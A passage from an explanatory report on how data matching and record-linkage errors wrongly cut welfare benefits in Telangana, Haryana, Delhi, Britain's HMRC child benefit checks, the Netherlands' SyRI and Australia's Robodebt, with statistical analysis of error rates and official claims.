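Masood petitioned the courts to review the deletions. The High Court dismissed the petition in March 2021 on the ground that the government had lifted its pandemic lockdown, in what the Supreme Court later called a "cryptic order". In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), told the state to carry out field checks of all the cards it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016, a total of 1.9 million according to the order. The court also told the state's chief secretary to explain what field checks, if any, officials had made before cancelling the cards.

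The state received 491,899 applications for re-verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. Because this is the approval rate for processed applications, it doesn't measure the share of deletions that were wrong. The Pulitzer Center nevertheless concluded that the state had wrongfully rejected at least 7.5% of the cards.

This figure also differs from the system's false match rate, which linkage researchers calculate by dividing the number of false links by either all the links a system makes or all the pairs of different people it compares. The state has published none of these numbers. Some approved families may have lost their cards for reasons unrelated to linkage. Others may have been ineligible in 2016 and become eligible since, for instance because they sold a car or lost a job.

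The refusals are also unreliable evidence that the software was right. Officials refused Bee a second time after admitting the first mistake, and a case like hers would count among the 190,263 applications that the state processed but did not approve. If one in ten of those refusals was wrong, about 17% of decided applications would have come from eligible families.

Dividing 15,471 by 1.9 million counts every pending application as failed and every family that didn't apply as ineligible. The resulting 0.8% looks much better for the state. The next table shows how much the total depends on such assumptions. All three rows accept the officials' decisions as correct.

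| Assumption | Eligible families | Share of deleted cards |
|---|---|---|
| Only the families approved by July 2022 were eligible | 15,471 | 0.8% |
| Pending applications succeed at the same rate, and nobody else was eligible | 37,000 | 1.9% |
| All deleted cards have the same share of eligible families as the decided applications | 143,000 | 7.5% |

None of these figures is an upper limit. About three-quarters of the households whose cards were deleted did not apply. Some had presumably died out, moved away or become better off, while others may never have heard that they could apply. The 7.5% figure could be too high for the whole group because eligible families had more reason to apply than ineligible ones, or too low because officials may have refused some eligible applicants by mistake.

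The Supreme Court had ordered checks of all the cancelled cards, whether or not the family applied. In Hyderabad alone, officials planned to re-verify 163,000 cards in 15 days, or nearly 11,000 a day. A random sample like the one in Jharkhand would have been quicker and more informative, because it would also have covered families who never applied.

### Which deletions did the software cause?

The 1.9 million figure includes deletions with other causes. The state's count of more than 1.86 million cancelled cards starts in 2014, two years before Samagra Vedika existed. In 2016 the system was only a pilot in the ration scheme, yet some large batches of deletions seem to date from that year. Parasa, writing for the fact-checking organisation Logically, traced a figure of 95,040 deleted cards in Medchal district to 2016.

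The Supreme Court's order doesn't mention software. The News Minute reported that, at the hearing, Masood's lawyer said the state had relied on a computer algorithm and wrong Aadhaar entries, and the judges noted that it had taken 17 parameters into account. Wrong Aadhaar entries are seeding errors like those that excluded families in Jharkhand, and a better name matcher would not prevent them.

In Hyderabad, the evidence points more directly to the search for assets. The civil supplies officer in charge told Siasat.com that the state had found people with four-wheeled vehicles or large property tax payments. The officer's statement doesn't show whether the state had identified the right people, because a family that owned a car and a family wrongly linked to a stranger's car would both appear under "vehicle".

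The court's order also leaves out families like Maher Bee's, who never had a card to cancel. Between 2014 and 2019 the state rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. False matches may have caused some of these rejections too, and even a perfect review of the cancelled cards would miss any applicants wrongly rejected this way.

The evidence shows that Samagra Vedika made false matches and that families lost or were refused food because of them. Reporters for Al Jazeera, which investigated the system in partnership with the Pulitzer Center, confirmed three cases in person, and Masood's petition lists about ten. The Pulitzer Center's estimate that several thousand exclusions were wrongful is plausible because the state approved 15,471 applications, but nobody outside the government can say how many of those families lost their cards because of a false match.

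### Amnesty's argument about savings

Amnesty International argues that the way governments justify these systems encourages them to flag too many people. The state has to show that the software finds enough fraud to be worth its cost. Lowering the match threshold finds more fraud, but also wrongly flags more eligible families.

The sales material gives some support to this. Posidex says on its website that the system can save a state government "a few hundred crores every year" (a crore is 10 million rupees). In its presentation to the World Bank, Telangana's IT department listed the financial benefits of reducing leakage first and mentioned the risk of false accusations much later.

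Amnesty notes that developers often set thresholds by assigning a cost to each type of error, as Tepping's cost rule does. If they count only the government's costs, a wrongful deletion appears to cost nothing, because the state saves as much by cutting off an eligible family as an ineligible one. The rule would then favour linking every pair of records. A savings total has the same flaw, since it rises with every deletion, whether or not the family was eligible.

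This argument about incentives is good and would apply to any agency that reports its success as money saved, but it doesn't show that Telangana chose a low threshold. The false match between the two Syeds could have come from a strict threshold combined with poor data. A state also has reasons to avoid mistakes, such as lawsuits and angry voters. To settle the question, someone would need to see the threshold or test the software.

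Amnesty tried to test Samagra Vedika. The state had refused journalists' requests for the source code and data formats, saying the company had "rights over" them. Indian law exempts trade secrets from disclosure unless the public interest is greater, and Amnesty found that officials hadn't considered this exception. Researchers therefore planned to buy access to EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based. They would submit invented records containing a known number of true matches and see which matches the software found. They wanted to measure its accuracy and find out whether it excluded eligible people arbitrarily or treated some groups worse than others.

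Amnesty International spent a year on its investigation but couldn't complete it because the software cost too much. In *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024), Amnesty researcher David Nolan said that a lack of regulation and transparency makes such investigations "extremely challenging". Posidex did not respond to Amnesty's findings before publication.

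Even a completed audit would have left much unknown, because EntityMatch is not identical to Samagra Vedika and the state may have used different settings. The accuracy test also concerned duplicate welfare claims, whereas Bee's application failed because of a link to a car. The audit could still have shown whether the matcher tends to merge people with names like Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali.

### The state's defence

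Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, told Al Jazeera that the old system of in-person checks was opaque, depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. His argument deserves some weight, because an official who visits a home can demand a bribe or favour a friend, while a computer search applies the same rules to everyone. But the software's mistakes need to be compared with those of the officials it was meant to guide, and there are no published figures for either. Ranjan said that several departments had tested the system on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy", but without the results we can't tell what they measured.

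Ranjan said in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) that the algorithm filtered out spurious applications with up to 95% efficiency, compared with 84% before. This seems to be the share of ineligible applicants that the system catches. If so, it doesn't measure the share of eligible applicants who are wrongly flagged, which is the figure that matters to Bee. The improvement might have come from better data, or from a lower threshold for flagging applicants, in which case more eligible families would have been wrongly flagged too.

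Ranjan added that officials check cases individually when they overlook genuine beneficiaries, and that Al Jazeera had highlighted only a "single case" of wrongful exclusion. The investigation described more than one case, and by then the state had approved thousands of re-verification applications.

### New cards in Telangana

For years, a family that lost its card had little chance of getting another. The minister quoted in Deccan Chronicle said the previous government had added only about 49,000 cards in ten years. The minister belongs to a rival party, but the claim fits Maher Bee's experience, since the court's ruling in her favour depended on new cards that the state wasn't yet issuing.

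The government that took office in December 2023 kept Samagra Vedika for the next round of ration applications, South First reported in January 2024. Masood said then that the Supreme Court was still hearing the petition, and that the chief secretary had told the court a million people had reapplied after the deletions. That is about twice the number of re-verification applications the state had received by July 2022. The difference may be due to later applications, or to counting people instead of cards.

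Masood, the system's best-known critic, wanted officials to check cases in person and tell applicants when they had rejected them. But Masood was not against matching records, and asked the government to verify the ration list against Aadhaar, census and electoral data.

The state later changed how it chose families. Siasat.com's *Telangana govt to begin ration card distribution from March 1* (2025) reported that officials had used a household survey to identify 668,000 families for new cards and would invite objections at local meetings. Neighbours there could probably say whether a rickshaw puller owned a car. Hyderabad Mail's *Hyderabad tops beneficiaries under Telangana food security scheme* reported that by 2026 the state had issued 1.51 million new cards under the new government and had more than 10.5 million in total. Some of the new cards may have gone to families who had wrongly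 lost their old ones. The state may still run names through Samagra Vedika.

### Living pensioners on Haryana's list of the dead

The northern state of Haryana linked records differently. It gave each family an eight-digit number, collected its members' Aadhaar numbers, and used Aadhaar-based authentication to match them to records of births, deaths, land, tax and electricity use. In 2020, it made enrolment in this family database, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, compulsory for welfare. Many eligible people still lost their benefits, although a shared number should prevent most confusion between people with similar names.

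The best-known of them is Dhuli Chand, whose pension stopped in 2022 because the database listed him as dead. Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reports that his family went to government offices at least ten times, five of them with him, without success. That September, aged 102, he put on wedding clothes and rode through the town of Rohtak in a chariot, with a band and a sign announcing that he was alive. He got his pension back after meeting a local politician.

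Over three years, Haryana stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows on the ground that they had died. Most of them may well have been dead. There is clearer evidence of wrongful exclusion from August 2023, when the chief minister, Manohar Lal Khattar, said that the state had halted 63,353 old-age pensions on the basis of the family database and later found 44,050 (70%) of those pensioners eligible.

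This is stronger evidence than Telangana's 7.5%, because the total covers all the old-age pensions the database had halted, not just those whose holders applied for a review. It is also an admission by the politician who launched the programme. But it includes wrongful exclusions from all causes, and the government didn't answer when reporters asked whether data entry or the software was responsible.

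Some of the errors look unrelated to linkage. The database listed Daya Kor, a 64-year-old widow, and her nine-year-old granddaughter as each earning 600,000 rupees a year. When neither electronic records nor a field visit could establish a family's income, the state estimated it with what it called "logic-based artificial intelligence". Whether the figure came from a bad estimate or a typing error, a simple check for children with high incomes would have caught it.

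An error can also remain in one database after it has been corrected in another. Ram Chander and his wife Ompati, both 60, lost their pensions in March 2022 because the database listed them as dead. Their status there was changed to "Alive" in July, but another government database still listed them as dead, and the couple had to see a senior district official in person before their payments resumed. In Kor's case, her son said that officials required an income certificate to correct the family record, and the family record to issue the certificate.

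After a public outcry, Haryana set up camps to review the data, and Khattar said that the state had fixed most of the errors, but similar cases continued. The Tribune reported that a man in Fatehabad district, whose wife had died the year before, went to renew his pension and discovered that the state had recorded both of them as dead. An official said that the family database didn't have his updated Aadhaar details, which might explain why the system failed to find him but doesn't justify recording him as dead.

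### Delhi's check against tax records in 2026

In July 2026 Delhi cancelled 179,825 ration cards covering 745,107 people, more than a tenth of the cards in the territory. The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026) reported that about 144,000 of the cards belonged to families over the income limit, according to data from the national tax authority. About 35,000 more belonged to people who had collected no grain for over a year. Delhi also removed 4,987 people who were drawing rations on dead people's cards, and 29,391 with duplicate cards.

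The income limit was 120,000 rupees a year when officials ran the check. Delhi raised it to 250,000 rupees in July, the same month as the cancellations. The tax authority had reported that at least one member of each of these households earned more than 600,000 rupees, so they would have failed under the new limit too, provided the tax records were current and belonged to the right people.

Because 600,000 rupees is far above the limit, a small mistake in someone's recorded income, or a modest pay cut since their last tax return, wouldn't change the outcome. A false match still could, because a stranger's salary can be any size. If Delhi linked the records by Aadhaar and tax numbers, confusions like the one between the two Syeds should be rare, although a clerk could still have attached the wrong number to a card. The income cancellations removed about 4.5 people per card, so each wrong link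 would take rations from several people.

Checks like this one can be justified. Delhi had more than 300,000 long-pending applications and planned to issue about 200,000 new cards. If most of the families who lost their cards really earned five times the old limit, removing them made room for people who needed the grain much more.

The central government leaves checking the flags to the states. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told Parliament that states are responsible for identifying ineligible and duplicate cards, and that it had advised them to verify cases properly, including in the field. Delhi could do this by visiting a random sample of the 144,000 households and asking whether anyone there earns 50,000 rupees a month.

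## What happened when Britain matched child benefit claims to travel records?

Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for 23,794 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country. It later found that about 14,400 of them were entitled to the money.

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 it is worth £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each other child, or about £195 a month for a family with two children. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reports in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving payments for years.

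### How a missing return became evidence of emigration

To find these families, HMRC asked the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, to search airline passenger data for child benefit claimants. HMRC supplied each claimant's name, birth date, home address and National Insurance number. Airlines don't ask passengers for that number, so the search presumably relied mainly on names and birth dates. The Home Office then told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

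Matching claims to travel records required two links, one from the claimant to a departure and another from that departure to a later return. If the system found a departure but no return, it treated the person as still abroad. Because HMRC inferred this disqualifying fact partly from not finding a return, a family could lose its benefit through a missed match as well as a false one.

A return could also be missing from the data altogether. Britain doesn't collect border-control data on people leaving, and its data on people arriving weren't on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. The search relied on details airlines submit before travel, which include people who never board. The Home Office had warned HMRC that these data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

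Journalists at The Detail, an investigative news site in Northern Ireland, found many of the affected families. The table combines cases from the site's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* and *'Deeply troubling'* with problems that the National Audit Office identified.

| What happened | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| HMRC told a woman with no passport that she had moved to Spain. | False match, or someone using her identity |
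| A father flew from Heathrow to Vienna and back, but HMRC had "no record" of his return. | Missed match, or a return missing from the data |
| A Belfast mother flew to Italy and came home through Dublin. | Gap in the data, because the land border has no passport checks |
| Families flew out and returned by ferry or the Channel Tunnel. | Gap in the data, because the search covered only flights |
| A child had a seizure at the departure gate and the family never left. | Error in the data, which included an unused booking |
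| HMRC questioned claims for children born after the supposed absence. | Wrong conclusion, even if the link was right |

Better matching could have helped only in the first two cases, if at all. The father, Simon Pilbrow, could not tell whether the airline had failed to submit a record of his return or the Home Office had failed to link it to him. Nobody has published how often each failure occurred, so the number of families whose benefit was wrongly suspended can't be used to measure linkage error.

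### What the pilot had shown

HMRC tested the method between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office flagged 4,262 of them. HMRC dropped 79 for reasons such as an ongoing enquiry, and another 527, or 12%, because payroll records suggested they still worked in Britain. It suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived in the country.

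HMRC eventually found 2,245 of those 3,656 claimants ineligible and 1,411 eligible, so 39% of the families whose benefit it had stopped were entitled to it. HMRC considered this a good result because 61% of its enquiries had found an ineligible claim, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit checks, and it took this as support for suspending payments immediately.

The method was worse at distinguishing eligible from ineligible claimants than that suggests. Including the cases that payroll records cleared, the Home Office had flagged 1,938 eligible claimants, about 1% of all the eligible people in the sample. The ineligible people it found also made up about 1% of the sample. About half the flags were therefore wrong, as in the earlier example with a 1% base rate.

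HMRC's first count of ineligible claimants seems to have been higher than the 2,245 that the National Audit Office later counted. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reported that the pilot had removed 2,600 people. The later figure is 14% lower, which is consistent with The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, which reported that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal.

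HMRC did not learn of the problem in Northern Ireland from the pilot, although the gap in data on travel through Ireland was already documented. In the 2025 rollout, 826 of the suspended claimants lived in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) were eligible. If Northern Ireland had the same share of cases in the pilot, about 127 pilot cases would have come from there. That would have been enough to notice a 90% error rate, but only if someone had broken down the results by place of residence.

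### Why HMRC moved the payroll check

Employers report wages to HMRC through the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system. In the pilot, experienced staff checked PAYE records for evidence that a flagged claimant had kept working in Britain during or after the supposed absence. If they found it, HMRC dropped the case before contacting the family.

For the rollout, HMRC moved this check to the end of the enquiry, after the family had lost its payments. The National Audit Office traced the decision to a workshop in May 2025 and found that the main reason was staffing. HMRC had planned to use experienced investigators from its tax credits work, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. The check takes some judgement, since a payment might be a pension or come from an international employer, and HMRC thought it too complicated for the temporary staff. No single senior official was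 responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the change.

By the end of October 2025, HMRC had trained the new staff to do a simpler version of the check, which led it to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November. This version was less thorough and may have cleared some people who really had left the country, but HMRC could probably have introduced it before the rollout and spared thousands of families a suspension.

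The missing check accounts for roughly half of the increase in the error rate. Without those 5,327 cases, HMRC would have suspended child benefit for 18,467 families, of whom at least 8,829, or 48%, were eligible. The actual share was 59%, compared with 39% in the pilot.

HMRC attributes the lower rate of ineligible claims to its decision, after problems emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made the check easier to pass, so some ineligible people may have kept their benefit. The pilot's demand for documents may also have excluded people who were entitled but couldn't produce them.

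The rollout also accidentally searched for absences over the previous five years, rather than the 12 months used in the pilot, and HMRC noticed only after it had begun. If each trip had a 1% chance of lacking a linked return, a family that travelled once a year would have a 1% chance of being flagged over one year and about a 4.9% chance over five. But HMRC said it missed the change because the share of claimants flagged had stayed about the same, so the real effect was probably smaller than this calculation implies.

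### The rollout

HMRC opened about 2,000 cases between late July and mid-September 2025, then began opening thousands a week. It began deciding cases in October, the first month in the monthly figures that its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave Parliament's Treasury Committee. HMRC had therefore scaled up before it knew how the early cases would turn out.

HMRC realised around mid-October that something was wrong, because more claimants were calling. But it opened 5,240 more cases in the week beginning 20 October, the most in any week, and stopped only at the end of the month. If it had continued, many more families would have lost payments, because the Home Office had sent it 40,537 flags.

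Staff made each decision to suspend a payment, and HMRC stresses that the process was not automated. Their review did little to protect claimants, because staff no longer had the payroll evidence that might have led them to reject a flag.

Proving eligibility was also harder than in the pilot, whose form had 14 questions. HMRC sent all claimants who had supposedly gone to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, a 14-page form with 73 questions, which it had not tested. It wanted the extra information because some people who move to Europe remain entitled under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. Families had to find bank statements, travel tickets, a school letter and medical records, and HMRC ended the benefit of those who didn't reply.

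### How many families lost payments wrongly?

Published counts range from about 3,700 to 17,000. They differ because HMRC was still deciding cases and corrected its early figures, and because one widely reported number leaves out the families cleared using payroll records.

| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,673 | 31 October 2025 | Claimants confirmed as eligible so far |
| 14,994 ("15,000") | 30 November 2025 | Claimants confirmed as eligible, later revised to 10,800 |
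| 17,048 ("17,000") | 31 December 2025 | Payments resumed; HMRC's revised count of eligible claimants is 12,800 |
| 13,700 | February 2026 | Claimants confirmed as eligible, after HMRC corrected its data |
| 8,829 ("over 8,000") | April 2026 | Eligible claimants, excluding 5,327 cleared by the payroll check |
| 14,156 | April 2026 | Eligible claimants, including those 5,327 |
| 14,400 | 27 July 2026 | Eligible claimants, with about 100 cases still open |

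The 15,000 figure comes from a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament (Tomlinson, 2025, *Child Benefit*), and the 17,000 figure comes from evidence to MPs described in Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Both were too high. HMRC said it had mistakenly included cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

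The National Audit Office's press release gives a figure of "over 8,000", which is too low as a count of wrongly suspended families. The 5,327 families cleared by the payroll check had also lost their payments without warning, because HMRC ran the check only after stopping the payments. The best current figure is 14,400, or about 61% of the cases closed.

Early reports that only about 4% of suspended claimants were ineligible were also misleading, because eligible families had good reason to reply quickly and so HMRC closed their cases first. According to HMRC's revised figures, the total found ineligible rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February.

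HMRC probably made many of those later findings because claimants did not reply. Civil Service World reported that claimants in the cases still open in January had not responded, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. That inference is reasonable for most of them, because someone living abroad has little to gain by answering, while a family in Britain would want its money back. But some residents may not have received the letter or understood it. Tina Pearson, the woman without a passport, thought hers was a scam and ignored it until her payments stopped. By July, reconsiderations had helped reduce the number of ineligible claimants to 9,300, and HMRC expected that the remaining reconsiderations might lower the ineligible share by another percentage point.

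### The savings and HMRC's defence

HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. That is about £6,500 for each ineligible claimant, or more than two and a half years of benefit for a family with two children, so the estimate presumably includes payments that would otherwise have continued for years. It also does not subtract the cost of running the scheme and correcting its mistakes. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year, partly because it planned to investigate more people.

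These savings are substantial, and some families really were claiming from abroad. HMRC also argues that travel data lets it contact fewer than 2% of claimants instead of regularly asking all of them to confirm their eligibility. That is a good argument for using the data to decide whom to ask, but it doesn't justify stopping payments before asking.

HMRC argued in an internal report, quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, that suspending payments protected public money and also had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". Pearson's case suggests that this is sometimes true. But HMRC could get the same effect by suspending payments only to people who fail to answer a first letter.

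Waiting a month for replies before stopping payments would have cost fairly little. If each of the 9,300 ineligible claimants had two children, the extra month of benefit would have come to about £1.8 million, or 3% of the estimated savings. Eligible families who replied in time could have kept their income.

HMRC apologised, backdated the payments it restored and offered compensation for financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. HMRC cites the low numbers of complaints and compensation payments as evidence about claimants' experience, but these are weak measures of harm because many people who go without money for weeks never complain. HMRC couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average to get their payments back.

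### Asking before suspending

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a different procedure. It now writes to a flagged claimant and allows a month for a reply while payments continue. If the claimant does not reply, HMRC suspends the benefit and allows another month before deciding whether to end it. Claimants need two types of evidence instead of four and can submit it online.

The payroll check again comes before any letter. HMRC also screens out claims for children born after the supposed absence, and the Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in its search. These changes address several of the failures in the rollout, but not all of them:

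- The payroll check can't clear people who are self-employed or out of work.
- HMRC excludes Northern Ireland residents who left through Ireland, but since April 2026 it has again included those travelling to other destinations. A mother who flies from Belfast to Italy and returns through Dublin could therefore still receive a letter.
- An unused booking can still look like a departure. The new form lets people declare that they didn't travel as planned, but they must then provide evidence that they live in Britain.

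Advice groups told HMRC that a month was tight because its letters can take weeks to arrive. (A later section considers how much notice agencies should give.)

The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC state how much risk it is willing to accept in such schemes, so that staff understand the limit and apply it consistently. It also recommended that HMRC monitor claimants' experience alongside savings, plan how eligible people can prove they qualify, and reassess the risks if it can't get the staff it planned for. HMRC has accepted all the recommendations.

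The recommendation on risk doesn't include a number, and it will matter whether wrongful suspensions are measured as a share of all recipients or of all suspensions. Before the rollout, HMRC estimated that its enquiries would affect less than 1% of child benefit recipients who were eligible, and that these people would face a "small additional administrational burden". The 14,400 wrongly suspended families are about 0.2% of all recipients, so the rollout stayed well within that estimate even though most of its suspensions were wrong.

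### Results since the restart

HMRC first opened 50 new cases a week and raised this to 100 in the second half of April. The pace must have risen sharply after that, because HMRC had opened almost 4,100 cases by 27 July. Marks reported that HMRC had closed about 650 of them and found almost half of those claimants ineligible, compared with 39% in the 2025 rollout.

This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. If HMRC had run its simplified payroll check before suspending anyone in 2025, about 49% of the remaining cases would have been ineligible, much the same as the new result. The new share may still rise, because the ineligible cases took longest to close in 2025. The improvement is clearer for eligible families, who can now respond to a mistaken flag before they lose any money.

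Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast for its first five years. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is considering a longer search period. It would include safeguards against investigating absences that began before the claim and against questioning the same person twice about the same risk. A longer period would find more people who emigrated years ago, but it would also pick up more old holidays where the return trip wasn't recorded, and families may no longer have the tickets to prove they came back.

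## What do SyRI and Robodebt show about matching data to detect fraud?

Nobody counted how many of HMRC's wrongful suspensions came from incorrectly linked records. Two better-known systems, SyRI in the Netherlands and Robodebt in Australia, aren't good evidence of how often software confuses one person with another either, though critics of data matching often cite them. Both compared records from different agencies to find people who had received too much public money. A Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI without learning how often its flags were right. In Australia, the government wrongly recovered hundreds of millions of dollars, although it had nearly always found the right person's tax record.

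### How SyRI joined and coded the records

SyRI is short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication". According to the English text of The Hague District Court's 2020 judgment, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878*, two or more public bodies could ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI for a particular project. These bodies included municipalities, the employee insurance agency, the Social Insurance Bank, the tax and immigration services, and the labour inspectorate. Together they could supply 17 categories of data, including data on work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

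Dutch agencies linked records in this way before SyRI's own legal basis took effect in 2014. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Unusually low use, for instance, might suggest that a claimant lived somewhere else.

In a SyRI project, a foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency combined the files and replaced names, citizen service numbers and addresses with codes. It kept a separate key file linking the codes to the originals. Software then checked the coded records against a risk model. When the model flagged a person, company or address, the foundation used the key to restore the identity and sent the data to the ministry. The foundation had to destroy its own project files within four weeks.

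Coding the data protects privacy but doesn't correct linkage errors. If the foundation had wrongly joined two people's files, the error would have remained after decoding. The citizen service number should make such errors rare when matching people, but addresses are less reliable.

Analysts at the inspectorate then examined the decoded data, looked for mistaken flags and chose the cases worth investigating. The minister sent a risk report on each case to the bodies that had requested the project, and could also send it to police or prosecutors who asked for it.

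After receiving a risk report, the agencies had to examine the discrepancy themselves before making any decision with legal consequences, and they couldn't use the report as their only ground for enforcement. But the ministry could keep the report in a register for up to two years without telling the person concerned, who would learn of it only by asking or if an investigation followed.

### How the risk model scored people

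The state told the court that the model consisted of risk indicators, links and a cut-off point. Each indicator was worth points, and less probable indicators were worth more. A case that scored below the cut-off produced no hit. One example of an indicator was a person renting several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. Another was a person receiving social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance meant for married couples.

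Giving more points to improbable facts resembles Fellegi–Sunter matching, which gives extra weight to agreement on a rare name. But a rare circumstance is evidence of fraud only if it is more common among people who commit fraud than among everyone else. If one household in 1,000 has an odd combination of records, and the share is the same among households that commit fraud, the combination should earn no points.

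Linkage errors also produce improbable combinations. If an agency attached a stranger's four cars to the record of a woman on social assistance, a model that gave improbable records higher scores might rank her near the top. We don't know whether this happened. Probability was only one factor in the score. The state said the inspectorate had validated the model, but showed the court no evidence that would let anyone check.

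### Why the court ruled against SyRI

Several civil society groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Two writers also sued, but the court declared their claims inadmissible because they hadn't given facts connecting them to SyRI's data processing. Such facts would have been hard to find, since the state didn't tell people when it used their data.

The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the dispute was about whether this was justified.

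The Hague District Court agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, citing uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. It also thought that governments should use new technology to do so. But it held that the law failed to strike a fair balance between this aim and the intrusion into private life, for two main reasons.

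The first was secrecy. The state would not disclose the risk model, its indicators or the data used in each project, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It described the model as a "simple decision tree", but the court could not verify this without the details. The court also could not tell whether the model treated people differently because of their income or immigration background, a particular concern because the state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The secrecy would also have made it hard for the subjects of risk reports to defend themselves. The inspectorate's manual check didn't satisfy the court, because how analysts made the final selection was secret too.

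The other reason was the amount of data. Each agency decided whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body assessed the whole collection before the minister approved a project. An official committee gave advice, but its members came from agencies with an interest in finding fraud.

The state's argument for secrecy has some merit, since a fraudster who knew the cut-off could try to stay below it. But a government can keep such details from the public and still let an independent body inspect them. Australia's ombudsman, for example, learned the minimum discrepancy that triggered a Robodebt review and agreed not to publish it. The Dutch ruling does not rule out a similar arrangement, because the court objected to secrecy without other legal safeguards to compensate for it. The court also declined to order the state to hand over the models from two projects, saying that the claimants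 could seek them through a separate procedure.

The court did not decide whether SyRI broke the European Union's rules on automated decisions, which a later section covers. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal and that Rotterdam and other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

The ruling ended SyRI by removing the legal force of the provisions on it, but left in place the section that lets agencies form alliances and exchange data to fight fraud. Dutch agencies could therefore go on comparing records without SyRI's risk model.

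### What SyRI's results could have shown

The judgment contains no false match rate and no figures on how many risk reports led investigators to fraud or how many people lost a benefit after such a report. The claimants said the projects had "not borne fruit", but the court held that the state didn't have to prove SyRI's effectiveness in advance. Teams had used SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014, and five more had begun since 2015.

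The ministry should have been able to measure how often the reports were right, because participating agencies had to tell it the outcome of each report within 20 months of a project's start. The ministry then had to use this feedback to evaluate the model. A count of the reports that investigators confirmed would have been more useful than the state's assurance that it had validated the indicators.

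Even that count wouldn't give the false match rate, because investigators can also find nothing when the records were linked correctly. So SyRI is a strong example of why outsiders need to be able to test such a system, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how many eligible people such systems exclude.

### Robodebt usually found the right person

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian programme that tried to recover benefit overpayments from 2015 to late 2019. The main evidence on how it worked comes from *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), and from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Reclaiming a benefit is an adverse action too, and it can be harder on a family than a refusal because they have usually spent the money.

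The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, sent the tax office the names, birth dates and past addresses of people who had received benefits. It left out tax file numbers because the law restricted their use. The department sent about 80 million identities, more than three times Australia's population, presumably because many people appeared with several addresses or in several years. About six million matches came back, and the department used only those with the tax office's top three confidence ratings.

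The department told the ombudsman that about 20 mismatched identities occurred each year. This is probably an undercount, since a mismatch is recorded only if someone notices it. But the department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, so even 100 times as many mismatches would account for only about 0.3% of reviews.

Before the department launched its online system in July 2016, staff investigated only the 20,000 or so riskiest of about 300,000 discrepancies found each year. The new system changed what happened after a match, though Glenn was satisfied that the matching itself stayed the same. People complained about two errors in particular.

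### One employer under two names

The online system sometimes failed to match an employer in the tax data to the same employer in a claimant's earlier declaration. Glenn gives the example of a worker who reported earnings from "Maccas", an Australian nickname for McDonald's, when the tax office had the company's proper name. This kind of missed match can happen even when the system has identified the worker correctly.

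Suppose a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns a steady A$300 a fortnight and declares all of it, so she correctly receives A$450. If the system treats the same wages under two names as two jobs, it will calculate her earnings as A$600 and her entitlement as A$300. Over a year of 26 fortnights, she will appear to owe A$3,900.

Before July 2016, a compliance officer could have resolved a mismatch between company names by looking up the company's business number or calling the claimant. The online system had rules for ignoring small differences, such as a missing "Pty Ltd", but these didn't cover every nickname or trading name.

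Glenn doesn't say how often income was counted twice. A claimant he calls Mr R believed the system had treated one employer as two, but the department replied that both names had the same business number and that it hadn't duplicated the information. Mr R turned out to owe nothing once he gave his earnings over the phone.

### Annual income spread over fortnights

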